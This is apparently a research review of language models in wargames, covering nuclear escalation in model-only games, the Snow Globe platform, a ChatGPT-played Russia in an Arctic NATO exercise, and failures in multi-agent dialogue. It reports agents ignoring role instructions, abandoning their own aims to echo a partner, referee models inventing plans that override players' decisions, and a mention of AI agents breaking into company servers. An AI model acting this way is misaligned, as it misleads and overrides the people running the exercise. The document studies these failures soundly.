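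The 95% is also hard to compare with the low rates that Jensen and colleagues found, because it is a share of games and theirs are shares of answers. A model can rarely choose nuclear use and still use it in most games, because each game involves many choices. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of games that long would include it. Choices in a crisis are not independent, and Payne's models must have been more aggressive than that to reach 95%.

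### Did the models play the leaders or themselves?

Each model played both leaders over the tournament, and Payne found that it kept its characteristic style whichever side it played. He offers this as evidence that the models were not just acting out the Cold War, on which he loosely based the two states. This is a problem for an organiser who wants a model to play a particular adversary, because it suggests that the model's own habits affected its play more than the character described in the briefing.

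The models mentioned their personas in their written reasons. Gemini, playing Premier Beta, referred to its "intuitive with bravado" style and said that it used unpredictability as a tool. But a model can describe its persona correctly and still make decisions that don't fit it.

Claude and Gemini can be roughly compared using two games in the "first strike" scenario, where the wording of their reasons shows that both played President Alpha, a cautious leader, with the same menu of actions. Claude noted that its intelligence about an imminent attack was only moderately reliable, and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war by the fourth turn. Only Claude's play looks much like that of a president whose main concerns include avoiding war. However, Claude was facing Gemini while Gemini was facing GPT-5.2, and one game each proves little.

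The tournament cannot isolate the effect of a persona, because each persona came with its own instructions, army and arsenal. Alpha's leader, for example, was cautious but always played the aggressor, with instructions to press for advantage. To learn what the character sketch contributes, Payne would have had to give Alpha's forces and instructions to a leader with Beta's temperament.

The scenarios and scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. A concession lost territory and could help only if the opponent responded in kind. The "first strike" prompt said that success "requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that fired was arguably following instructions. In other scenarios, the prompt warned that backing down would drive away allies or encourage challengers.

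Deadlines seemed to have a large effect on GPT-5.2. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. But only particular scenarios had deadlines, including the first-strike one, so Payne could not separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. He also warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. Newer versions have since replaced the models he tested, as he expected they soon would.

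### Off-ramps until Red had an objective

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes games that went very differently. League and Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu.

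In the first version, the players avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson therefore suggest that escalation depends on the game's objectives and not on the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times and say that they cannot distinguish between the explanations. If three games without an objective had all stayed peaceful and three with one had all turned nuclear, for example, a split that clean would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the freedom to set aims and to write moves, and they don't know which one mattered.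 They also don't name the model.

If Red was still writing its own moves in the third version of their game, as it appears, then a model can use nuclear weapons without being given a menu that lists them. A demanding brief also doesn't make every model escalate. In Payne's game between two copies of GPT-5.2, both had a briefing that warned them not to back down, yet they played 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

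League and Dawson's result also shows why escalation is a poor measure of role fidelity. If Red compromises in the first two versions, it may be a poor copy of a state that has quarrelled over a border for decades. When Red is ordered to win and uses nuclear weapons, it may be following its brief too literally or playing that government well. The states were invented, so there is no real government to compare Red's behaviour with.

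### Are games between models wargames?

League and Dawson were partly replying to *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), in which Panda and Reddie argue that treating games played only by models as wargames is a "category error". They define wargaming as a method for studying how people think under strategic conditions. Players bring professional habits, private beliefs and a tolerance for risk that they may never have put into words, and the discussion afterwards helps bring these out. On this view, games between models provide data about models, and anyone who uses them to predict a human war has confused a search for the best strategy with a study of human judgement.

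NATO's definition of a wargame, which requires human players, supports Panda and Reddie. They would still use AI in wargames to write scenarios, help human players think through an adversary's replies, help the control team judge unusual moves and sort through notes after the game.

League and Dawson accept that games between models reveal more about models than about how humans would fight. But they argue that the definition of a wargame should cover any decision-maker, because human-AI teams may make more of the decisions in future. Their example is Lieutenant Commander Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, who plays a strategy game against a grandmaster and decides to aim for stalemate instead of victory. They see no reason why a game should stop being a wargame when Data is one of the players.

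Both sides agree about what the evidence covers, so their dispute over the word "wargame" matters less than it seems. Payne's 95% comes from three models in one game, and calling that game a wargame would not make the result a forecast of human behaviour. Panda and Reddie have the stronger argument when the organisers want to learn what a real adversary would do. League and Dawson have a good case when a real headquarters will have an AI adviser, because leaving the adviser out would make the exercise less realistic.

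A game in which a model plays Red and people play Blue is a wargame under either definition. But Blue's players react to what Red does, so if the model plays out of character, they may learn to beat an enemy unlike the one Red is meant to represent.

The two pairs of writers also disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie blame the training text. Published work on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't enter the training text. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because League and Dawson's players presumably had the same training in all three versions and escalated to nuclear use only in the last. The training text might explain which actions a model chooses once it has orders to win.

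Payne suggests that training on human ratings makes GPT-5.2 show restraint until a deadline overrides it, though he says an outsider cannot prove this. Panda and Reddie credit him with nearly the opposite idea, that such training makes models more escalatory.

### Finding the source of a strange move

Suppose that in the invented blockade crisis, a language model playing Red responds to four frigates by threatening a nuclear strike on Blue's capital. Blue's players complain that no real government would do this. The threat might come from the model's training, from a persona that describes Red's leader as reckless, or from an order to break the blockade whatever the consequences. It might also come from a menu that only let the model surrender, send the tankers out again or make a nuclear threat. The organisers can look for the cause by changing one of these factors and keeping the other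 three the same.

| Suspected source | What to change | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Give the same briefing to several other models | Only some of them make the threat |
| Persona | Replace the reckless leader with a cautious one | The threat becomes rare |
| Objective | Let Red set its own aims | The threat becomes rare |
| Menu | Let Red write any move it likes | Red chooses something the menu left out |

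Each version needs many runs because the same prompt often gives different answers, but repetition does not remove a model's bias. League and Dawson compare relying on repetition alone to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. Even after a thousand games with one model, only a comparison with something else would reveal its bias.

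Changing one factor at a time can also mislead, because the effect of one may depend on another. A cautious persona might restrain Red when Red sets its own aims but make no difference when Red has orders to win. That could be part of why the pacifists in the Taiwan game had so little effect, since they too had a president's instructions to follow. It is safer to test every combination of factors.

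League and Dawson propose a design of this kind for two of the four causes. They would run one fixed version of one model through one scenario, varying whether its aims are given or self-chosen and whether it chooses from a menu or writes freely. They estimate that the four combinations would take a few hundred games in total. With 75 games per combination, the margin of error on a difference between two combinations would be up to about 16 percentage points, small enough to confirm an effect as large as the one they think they saw. Adding two contrasting personas would double the combinations to eight and let the experiment test role fidelity as well as escalation. They leave comparisons between models to a later, more expensive study.

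The menu is the hardest of the four to test fairly. A formula can score a choice from a list, as Payne's did, but a move that Red writes in its own words needs a referee to interpret it. If that referee is a language model, switching from the menu to free writing also changes the referee, and the organisers can't tell which change affected the results. A fair test would need the same referee to rule on both kinds of move. An easier check is to keep the menu and add "None of the above", which Jensen and colleagues tried on a sample of their prompts.

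Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only what caused the threat, not whether a real Red would make it. To find that out, the organisers would need evidence from outside the model. They could give the same briefing to human experts, as Lamparth and colleagues did, or replay a historical crisis and compare the model's moves with the record. But in League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. That move matches the record, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that the AI was playing its role well. To catch such mistakes, League and Dawson suggest moving the scenario away from the real events in small steps and watching for the point at which the model stops reciting them.

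## Small games with human players and AI opponents or advisers

In two games from 2025, unlike in the experiments described so far, human players had to face a model's moves or decide whether to take its advice. In April, six people worked through a crisis with AI advisers at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. In November, fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior officers played against ChatGPT in the role of Russia. Neither game had a comparison group, so they are better evidence of how AI cells work and what players think of them than of how faithfully the cells play.

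### How Snow Globe turns a move into an outcome

In-Q-Tel ran the April game on Snow Globe, which Hogan and Brennen designed for games in which players can write any move they want. The software has three kinds of agent, which are components that each fill a role. Player agents write moves, and a control agent runs the game and rules on the moves. A team agent collects a response from each team member and passes the responses to a designated leader, who combines them into a joint move.

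The record of play is a "history", an ordered list of text entries, each linked to an agent. In an open game, control keeps one history for everybody, while in a closed game each player or team can have its own. The game world exists only in the history, and there is no separate map or count of ships.

For each move, the software builds a prompt from the history, the player's persona and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The players answer without seeing each other's plans. Control then receives all the plans with the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month" (or whatever period the turn covers). Hogan and Brennen add "Include unexpected consequences" so that the story contains events no leader ordered, such as riots or terrorist attacks.

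This is free adjudication without odds, tables or dice, and the instruction doesn't require control to say which plans succeeded. Hogan and Brennen print one turn in full. Azuristan and Crimsonia are fictional neighbouring countries with nuclear weapons. Tyriana, a province of Azuristan, has declared independence and asked for Crimsonia's protection. Both leaders have peaceful personas. Azuristan's president proposes talks, a stronger border, a publicity campaign for national unity, and investment and tax breaks for Tyriana if it stays. Crimsonia's premier offers Tyriana support but also proposes talks and promises to avoid provocation.

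According to control, both leaders do roughly what they said they would. Several Tyrianan leaders then unexpectedly defect to Azuristan, some foreign governments threaten sanctions if the talks fail, and ethnic tension flares up in both countries.

The narrative does not mention the offered investment and tax breaks. Control did not rule that the offer failed, so the president never learns whether money could have kept the province. The offer might have caused the defections, but the narrative gives no cause for them. A human president would learn very little from this turn.

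Hogan and Brennen say control's rulings commonly repeat from turn to turn and depart from the players' plans, usually by inventing new ones. Inventing a plan does little harm when a model wrote the original, but it would override a human player's decision. They don't report how often control does this, or whether it has ever happened to a human player.

A person can take over any seat through a web page that shows the prompt the model would have received and sends the typed answer back to the game. Organisers can also give the control agent's job to a person, which is probably the simplest protection against invented orders.

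### Hawks, doves and a preference for talks

Hogan and Brennen used the same crisis to test whether personas affect the outcome. They wrote a "dove" and a "hawk" persona for each leader and ran three of the four possible pairings 20 times each, with a single move covering one year. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of the 20 runs with two doves, 4 with a dovish Azuristan and a hawkish Crimsonia, and 14 with two hawks. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 4 and 14 is very unlikely to be.

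They contrast this with Lamparth and colleagues' finding that pacifists and sociopaths chose much the same actions. But those players differed in temperament, whereas Snow Globe's differ in their objectives. A Snow Globe dove must avoid war "at all costs", while Crimsonia's hawk must unite its people "even if it requires starting a war". The result therefore fits League and Dawson's suggestion that a model's aims drive escalation, but it doesn't show that a model can act out a character.

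Another problem is that control wrote the story in which war did or didn't break out, so the counts reflect control's storytelling as well as the leaders' choices. Counting the leaders who ordered an attack would have separated the two. Hogan and Brennen also didn't pair a hawkish Azuristan with a dovish Crimsonia, so it is unclear whether the ten extra wars required two hawks or only a hawkish Azuristan.

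Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) report in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* that, in later tests, Mistral 7B, a small open model, often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when this contradicted its persona. The larger GPT-3.5 did so less. If an organiser used Mistral 7B to play an aggressive Red, it might keep proposing talks, and Blue's players could wrongly conclude that their firmness had worked.

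Small models remain attractive because they run on an ordinary gaming laptop, so confidential material can stay on site. *Ice Orb*, a later package based on Snow Globe, uses a light local model by default, but its instructions recommend trying a model such as GPT-4o for better results. An organiser with secret material who can run only a small model locally may therefore have to accept a Red that stays in role less reliably.

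### Six players and their advisers

Brennan and colleagues, of In-Q-Tel and the CIA's digital directorate, tried AI advisers twice. For a preliminary play-test, they asked participants what they wanted in an assistant and made each a personalised one, running on Mistral 7B. The assistants behaved surprisingly alike. Some participants used them as search engines and grew frustrated because the model's training data ended in 2022 and it had no information about current events.

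For the April game, the team switched to GPT-4o, gave the players a user guide with sample prompts and let them choose from six ready-made personas. The Pacifist preferred the least aggressive course of action, and the Aggressor preferred the most aggressive. The Tactician focused on immediate problems, and the Strategist focused on long-term ones. "Detail Oriented" produced specific plans, while "Big Picture" kept to overall goals. The six players worked with their advisers and each other on a response to a crisis between countries with invented names.

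The Aggressor produced a detailed list of military options when a player asked for them, but almost any model would have done that. The Tactician's answer to a question about Ukraine is better evidence of a working persona, because it covered both the short and the long term but steered the player towards Ukraine's immediate role. This is only one answer, though, and Brennan and colleagues don't report putting the same question to the Strategist, which would have been an easy check.

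In a survey afterwards, the players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Everyone who responded agreed their adviser "seemed accurate". Three-quarters of participants said it helped them or their team achieve their goals, and three-quarters said it suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Half said it could handle ambiguous prompts, and the rest were neutral.

Brennan and colleagues don't say how many of the six players answered the survey. It can't have been all six for every figure, because three-quarters of six is four and a half. Four replies would fit all these figures, since three people out of four is three-quarters and four whole-number ratings that add up to 17 average 4.25. No other number of replies up to six gives that average with whole-number ratings. If four people answered, one person could have moved the average by a quarter of a point by changing their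 rating by one.

Even six enthusiastic replies would show only that the players liked their advisers. An adviser can seem accurate to someone who never checks it, and according to the chat logs, only one player asked for sources and reasoning. That player had far more experience writing prompts than the others. No group played the same crisis without advisers, so we can't tell whether the advice improved the team's plan. The new courses of action are the most promising result, because a team can ignore many bad ideas and still benefit from one good one, although six colleagues discussing a problem also give each other new ideas.

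The logs are more useful as a record of how people use an adviser. The players used theirs to get oriented, look up facts, clarify concepts, compare options, organise information and draft their recommendations, and their use changed as the game went on. Answers ran from a single line to more than 1,000 words, and the long ones seemed to put players off, though the survey didn't cover this. An organiser with timed turns should probably limit the length of an adviser's answers.

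Both Snow Globe papers defend language models' tendency to hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. They argue that a model must invent things to play in a fictional world or narrate unplanned events. This argument is fair for Azuristan, where there are no facts to get wrong, but weaker when players ask about real countries, as one did about Ukraine, because invented answers can put false information into the game.

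### A ChatGPT Russia in the Arctic

The Arctic game was set entirely in the real world. The National Security Institute at George Mason University in Virginia ran it to test whether an off-the-shelf model, with some structured prompting, could play Russia credibly. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the fifteen human players came from twelve NATO countries and represented their own governments. The model, which Wolfe calls "ChatGPT 4.0", made all of Russia's decisions.

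In the scenario, Russia has anchored a drilling platform with a Northern Fleet escort near Svalbard, inside the zone where Norway controls economic activity. NATO has to decide whether this is a commercial venture or a military encroachment. Both sides made opening moves at the same time. In later turns, each country first submitted its own priorities, and the players then had thirty minutes to reach a majority decision. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, though individual countries could still act.

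The model received the same scenario information as the players. Each turn, it had to produce one national decision, which could include several actions. It made the last move of the five-turn game. A gamemaster added new developments and checked the model's output for obvious errors but did not rewrite its decisions. Wolfe does not describe a referee ruling on whether each move worked.

The prompt described Russian decision-making as a bargain between institutions, each with a numerical weight. Putin's regime had the largest weight, and the defence and foreign ministries and two civilian intelligence services, the FSB and the SVR, had smaller ones. Risky moves incurred an escalation penalty, which was the average of three risks: retaliation by NATO, disapproval from China and instability at home. The weights could change during play. The defence ministry gained 0.1 if NATO used force, and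 the foreign ministry gained 0.1 if diplomatic backlash grew.

Wolfe doesn't print the weights or the full formula, so the numbers below are invented, on the assumption that the model subtracts the penalty from each option's benefit. Norway has sent a patrol ship to inspect the platform, and Russia is considering two replies that its institutions like equally well.

| | Fire on the patrol ship | Block its path and protest at the UN |
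|---|---|---|
| Benefit, weighted across institutions | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Risk of NATO retaliation | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Risk of Chinese disapproval | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Risk of instability at home | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Penalty (average of the three risks) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Score | −0.08 | 0.42 |

Blocking the ship scores 0.50 more than firing. If NATO uses force, the defence ministry's weight might rise by 0.1. If the ministry rates firing at 0.9 and blocking at 0.5, firing then gains 0.09 and blocking gains 0.05, which cuts the gap to 0.46. At that rate, NATO would have to use force thirteen times before Russia fired back, but the game had only five turns.

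The real weights may have been less lopsided, but Wolfe reports that the 0.1 adjustments made no meaningful difference to the model's behaviour. The model may also have treated the weights as a general hint about whose interests matter most, rather than doing the sum. Wolfe gives no scores for individual turns that would show which happened.

### Recognisable, but too rational

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia assessed the model's play and found much of it familiar. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. Participants and specialists found this preference for ambiguity and deniability realistic.

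The moves also affected the human players. After the reply to the boarding, some wanted to keep up the pressure, while others urged restraint for fear of losing the public argument. This disagreement is the best evidence in the game that a software Red can give people something worth arguing about, whether or not it behaves as real Russians would.

The specialists found the model too methodical. It made no nuclear threats, tried no private calls between heads of state and never reacted out of proportion. One specialist observed that the Kremlin is not always seen as logical and measured. Another described Russian escalation as a repeated game of chicken, which the model hardly played. The model's Russia also carried out every plan without the bottlenecks, corruption and garbled reports that often hamper the real one.

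Some participants complained that the model kept up its pressure whatever NATO did. The model was cautious but unresponsive, adding a little pressure each turn without escalating sharply or backing off. The experts said that real Russian leaders have swung between restraint and sudden, disproportionate action.

Participants also complained that being unable to interpret Russia's intentions made the game less realistic. The model wrote a short rationale each turn and one line for each institution's view, but these mostly described what a move accomplished rather than why it was better than the alternatives. Evaluators need Red's reasons, but players in a closed game should have to infer them from its actions.

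The model declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and cited the 1974 SOLAS Convention, a treaty on safety at sea. Latvia's attaché pointed out during play that the treaty doesn't provide for such zones. Wolfe lists this among the model's factual errors, but also praises the model for inventing a legal framework that forced the allies to debate how to answer it. Both comments seem to be about the same claim. If so, it was either a clever Russian bluff or a hallucination, and the model's stated reasons don't settle which. The model made a clearer mistake in the first turn, when it offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. The gamemaster's light review let both through.

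### How the prompt produced the caution

Wolfe traces most of the experts' complaints to the institute's own prompt.

| What experts noticed | What the prompt contained or left out |
|---|---|
| No disproportionate risks | A penalty for escalation, and nothing that favoured brinkmanship |
| A bureaucracy instead of a personal ruler | A "coordinated apparatus" under Putin, with no account of his temperament or appetite for risk |
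| The same steady pressure every turn | Adjustments of only 0.1 |
| Moves without a clear purpose, such as proposing a UN conference on the Arctic environment | No strategic objective fixed at the start |
| Too few aggressive covert operations | No weight for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency |
| Reasons that explained little | No request to compare the chosen move with the alternatives |

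A model that follows this prompt well will seem un-Russian to anyone who thinks Russian leaders gamble. So when the experts criticised or praised the model, they were partly judging the institute's description of Russia. Wolfe credits the scoring with steering the model towards pressure short of open conflict, the behaviour the experts found most realistic.

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation, and his models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. The contrast suggests that scoring matters a great deal, though the two games also differed in models, scenarios and length.

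Wolfe also suggests that language models default to reasonable, consensus-style answers because of the texts they learn from. One game with one prompt can't separate this from the effect of the penalty, but the institute could test for it by replaying the boarding incident many times with and without the penalty. Wolfe instead proposes richer prompts that include a profile of the leader and specify large changes in behaviour after a humiliation. These might well satisfy the experts, but nuclear threats that a model makes because it was instructed to wouldn't show any insight into Russia either.

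### What expert opinion can't settle

The game had no human Red team. Wolfe acknowledges that the experts' judgement stood in for real Russian adversaries or allied officials playing them. Without a human team for comparison, a verdict such as "too rational" is hard to interpret. Retired officers playing Russia from the same briefing, with the same penalty for escalation, might have been just as measured. If so, the complaint would apply to the briefing or to wargames in general, not to AI.

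The attachés also knew they were facing a machine, and people who expect a machine to be logical may notice its logic more. Everyone was also comparing one short crisis with decades of Russian conduct. Making no nuclear threats in one dispute over a drilling platform isn't necessarily out of character for Russia. Only repeated games could show whether the model ever makes such threats.

A better test would give a human team and the model the same briefing, remove anything that identified the author from their written moves, and ask specialists to rate both. The National Security Institute had already run a game with part of this design. Former senior American officials and GPT-4 each played the United States, with the same scenario and inputs. The human players had held the kind of jobs they were playing, which is harder to arrange for a team playing Russia because few institutes can recruit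 former members of its Security Council.

Mather, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, told SIGNAL Media that replicating an adversary is a "much harder question" for language models than replicating one's own side. Even the better test would show only whether the model plays Russia as convincingly as Western officers do. That would be enough for many exercises, since Western officers would usually play Russia otherwise.

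The missing comparison is a common problem in wargaming. Reviewers writing in War on the Rocks found that most self-described analytic wargames lack sufficient control baselines, largely because resources are short. Software should make some comparisons easier to run, because a model can replay Red's decisions overnight. For example, it could generate fifty versions of Russia's next reply to the same recorded moves by the attachés, who wouldn't have to play again.

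### An opponent built to win

On 14 October 2026 the US Marine Corps announced a tournament in which service members will play online against an AI adversary made by the company Strategy Robot (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*). The adversary uses computational game theory to generate and compare courses of action and, according to the announcement, doesn't follow a script. The tournament is due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027.

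There are two scenarios, a battle between carrier strike groups and one with drone swarms. Both run on Command Professional Edition, a commercial simulation that calculates the results of combat, so the players won't depend on a language model's rulings. A language model will serve only as an analyst, which players can question after a game about their decisions and weaknesses. This is a coaching version of the analysis at the Naval War College's Global 21 game that Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*.

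Strategy Robot's adversary is meant to outmanoeuvre people, and the announcement mentions no requirement that it fight like a particular navy. Playing against a Red that always finds the strongest reply is good practice, but players may learn to expect moves that a real opponent's doctrine or politics would rule out.

The scoring will also limit what the standings can show about how people compare with machines. According to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps' New 'Fight Club' Pits Humans Against AI* (2026), players must complete at least five games in each scenario, and only their five best scores in each will count. Someone who plays thirty games and does well in five could finish above someone who plays five and does fairly well in all of them. This is a sensible way to encourage practice, but anyone who wants to know how often people beat the AI will need the results of every game.

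The side a player gets could matter too, if one fleet is stronger. In its tournaments between people, Marine Corps University uses mirrored matches, in which two opponents play two games at once so that each plays both sides. Mirrored matches against the AI would help separate its skill from its fleet's advantages.

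## How AI agents fall into disputes over roles

The specialists on Russia who found ChatGPT's play too rational were talking to people, who could discuss the complaint and move on. If AI agents fill several cells, one agent can make the same complaint about another in the middle of a turn, and both can keep writing until they reach a limit set in the software.

A discussion of the game can turn into a dispute over roles within a message or two. Suppose an analyst agent comments that Blue's frigates will probably catch Red's tankers. The referee's ruling will settle that. But if the analyst writes that Red's government would never risk its tankers, the ruling won't resolve the objection, which is about whether the Red agent is playing its role properly. The Red agent then defends its reading of the role, which gives the analyst something new to dispute.

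Most of the evidence on such exchanges comes from agents working outside wargames, where they wrote programs, booked hotel rooms or fought goblins in games. Researchers have watched agents lose their roles, fail to stop talking and give in to each other. The claim that these failures would combine into a dispute that uses up a turn in a wargame is an inference.

### Flipped roles and endless goodbyes

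In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) paired two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo on a shared task. One copy played a user who gives instructions, such as a stock trader who wants a trading program, and the other played an assistant who carries them out, such as a programmer. The researchers used 50 roles for each side and 10 tasks for each pair of roles, which produced 25,000 conversations.

The assistant's prompt included the words "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" Some assistants gave orders anyway, and the users followed them. Others repeated the user's instruction back, or promised to do something and never did it. Some pairs of agents thanked each other or said goodbye over and over, and some of them recognised that they were in a loop but couldn't leave it.

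The loops suggest that telling agents to notice when a discussion is going nowhere won't be enough to prevent stalls unless the software does something when an agent notices. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) includes "detection without consequence" in its classification of failures among agents that work for different people and hold private information.

Li and colleagues ended a conversation if the assistant gave an instruction, the user gave none for three rounds, the user declared the task done, or the conversation reached 40 messages. These fixed rules make sense for collecting data, where one spoiled conversation in 25,000 hardly matters. In a wargame, though, a cell would lose its move if its conversation ended at the first slip.

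Role flips are easy to detect if each role has its own format. *Under the Surface* (2024) searched CAMEL conversations for the labels "Instruction:" and "Solution:" and counted a flip when a message carried only the other role's label. Messages with neither label, often apologies or empty praise, counted as interruptions. Wargame organisers could label moves and rulings in the same way, but the check would miss a ruling that a player labelled "Move", such as a Red agent writing "the frigates fail to find us".

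GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so CAMEL is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does now. For frequencies, researchers often use MAST, a classification of failures in teams of language models that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Its figures are 15.7% for repeated steps, 12.4% for failure to recognise when to stop, 11.8% for disobeying the task's instructions and only 1.5% for disobeying an assigned role. These appear to be shares of all the failures found, so they don't show how many conversations went wrong. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports identical figures for its own agents, so they shouldn't count as a second finding.

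On these figures, agents rarely step outside their roles but often fail to finish. However, the agent teams studied in MAST shared a goal, a coordinator and a workspace, while Red and Blue share none of these. Repetition isn't always harmful. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. An organiser who stopped every repetitive discussion would probably stop some useful ones.

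### When an agent gives in

Agents with opposing aims don't necessarily quarrel. In *Echoing* (2025), Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues had language models bargain with each other as customers and sellers. Each agent had private instructions, its own tools and a secret scoring rule, and saw only the other's messages. The researchers tested 22 versions of the customer against three sellers, in hotel booking, car sales and supply-chain purchasing. Including an additional medical test, they collected more than 2,500 conversations.

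Echoing occurs when an agent abandons its identity and adopts its partner's language or aims. In one conversation, a customer agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a room package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73% of conversations, whatever it was buying, and GPT-5 in 2 to 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply-chain purchases, so a model that keeps its role in one scenario may lose it in another.

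The researchers analysed only the 93% of conversations that ended in a deal. If they had checked only whether the agents finished, they would have counted every case of echoing they found as a success. They used GPT-4o to identify echoing, and it agreed with human reviewers on about 91% of a sample of 150 conversations. The 9% disagreement matters little for an echoing rate of 70%, but it is as large as the lowest rates in the study.

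Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for other models, and making them reason more did not change the rate. Telling the customer agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's success did not stop echoing in the models most prone to it. Making each agent state its role in a separate field of every message worked best, cutting the rate to about 9%. But Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, so its effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash is unknown.

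A Red agent that echoed an analyst would start to assess its own plan, agree that it was unrealistic and submit the move the analyst preferred. Blue would then be fighting the analyst's idea of Red. This distortion is harder to notice than a stall because the turn still finishes on time.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised each other's views and a correct minority opinion disappeared. It suggests that such a loss is most likely when every agent can comment on every other for a fixed number of rounds. In the Taiwan game, Lamparth and colleagues' simulated officials also agreed too readily, but one model wrote all their parts.

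There is therefore stronger evidence that agents give in than that they quarrel stubbornly. Even the loops that Li and colleagues describe were polite. An organiser should worry at least as much about a Red agent that concedes as about one that won't stop arguing.

### Heroic speeches in the line of fire

Like a wargame, Dungeons & Dragons has opposing sides and a referee, the Dungeon Master. In *Setting the DC*, which Ziyi Zeng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego and the University of Pennsylvania presented in December 2025, language models could fill every role. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on 27 combat scenarios, each with four heroes against a group of monsters. According to UC San Diego's *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls*, the models also played against more than 2,000 experienced human players.

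ScienceBlog's *What Happens When ChatGPT Rolls the Dungeons & Dragons Dice* explains that the model playing Dungeon Master had to call software functions to check the line of sight, roll the dice and update the target's health, rather than simply announce that an arrow had hit. Models still sometimes checked whether an attack was valid, were told it wasn't, and tried it anyway. Errors about the state of the game affected 1% of Claude's actions and 4.3% of DeepSeek's. Petrova (2026), in *Researchers are using Dungeons & Dragons to find the breaking points*, reports that such errors became more common as the games went on.

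The study scored acting and tactics separately, and the two sometimes conflicted. Paladins, a class of holy knights, made heroic speeches for no reason while stepping into the line of fire. This might make a paladin convincing, but it is bad play if the goal is for the party to survive. Zeng and colleagues write that narration in the right style "can diverge from task optimality". They didn't measure whether the players argued about these conflicts.

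Newer models are better at combat. Ismayilov, Kara and Oktay (2026) found in *DungeonBench* that leading models often win single encounters but budget their resources badly over a series of them. Models still have difficulty keeping a story consistent, particularly when a player challenges it. If a referee changes its facts when a player objects, that player has good reason to object again. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested consistency with 100 story worlds based on film synopses, in which a narrator had to keep to certain facts and commitments. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored only 42%.

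### Four sources of dispute

When a persona is vague, agents can cite it to support opposing actions. If Red's leader is described as "defiant but pragmatic", an agent can justify either running a convoy under fire or offering to negotiate. The same happens among people. In Millennium Challenge, Van Riper cited the persona of Red's general to justify using sarin, while the exercise director cited it to forbid sarin.

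Even with a precise persona, agents may judge moves by different standards. One standard is realism, meaning the real government might make the move. Another is usefulness, meaning the move gives the players the problem they came to practise. An early surrender by Red may be realistic but ruin the exercise. If a prompt tells Red to "act realistically and keep Blue under pressure", it includes both standards without ranking them, so an objector who loses on one can switch to the other. Organisers can settle some standards before play. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) contains an exercise about what a group of AI agents intended when they broke into a company's servers, and the exercise fixes in advance what the actors will accept as proof of intent.

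Unequal information makes a sensible move look out of character. In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?*, Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney of RAND offer a way to think about this. They count at least four "entities" in any interaction between two people: the two people and each one's mental model of the other. Trouble tends to start when one of these models is wrong. They add that people read other people well but often misread machines, so using a machine as a player adds another source of error.

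Three cells make nine entities, counting the cells themselves and their six mental models of one another, and four cells make sixteen. A role dispute also involves the government that Red represents. The analyst judges Red's move against its own idea of that government, while Red works from a different idea and a secret briefing. Neither can check its idea against the real government during the game. In a closed game, Red may also have to keep its best reason for a move to itself. Withholding information from its own team would normally be a failure for an agent, but it may be part of playing Red well.

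Worman and Rooney's warning is about people facing machines, so it applies less directly to agents facing each other, though an agent also has to infer the other's reasons from its messages. Worman and Rooney conclude that AI is safest where organisers can cross-check its results, and a claim that Red is acting out of character is among the hardest things in a wargame to cross-check.

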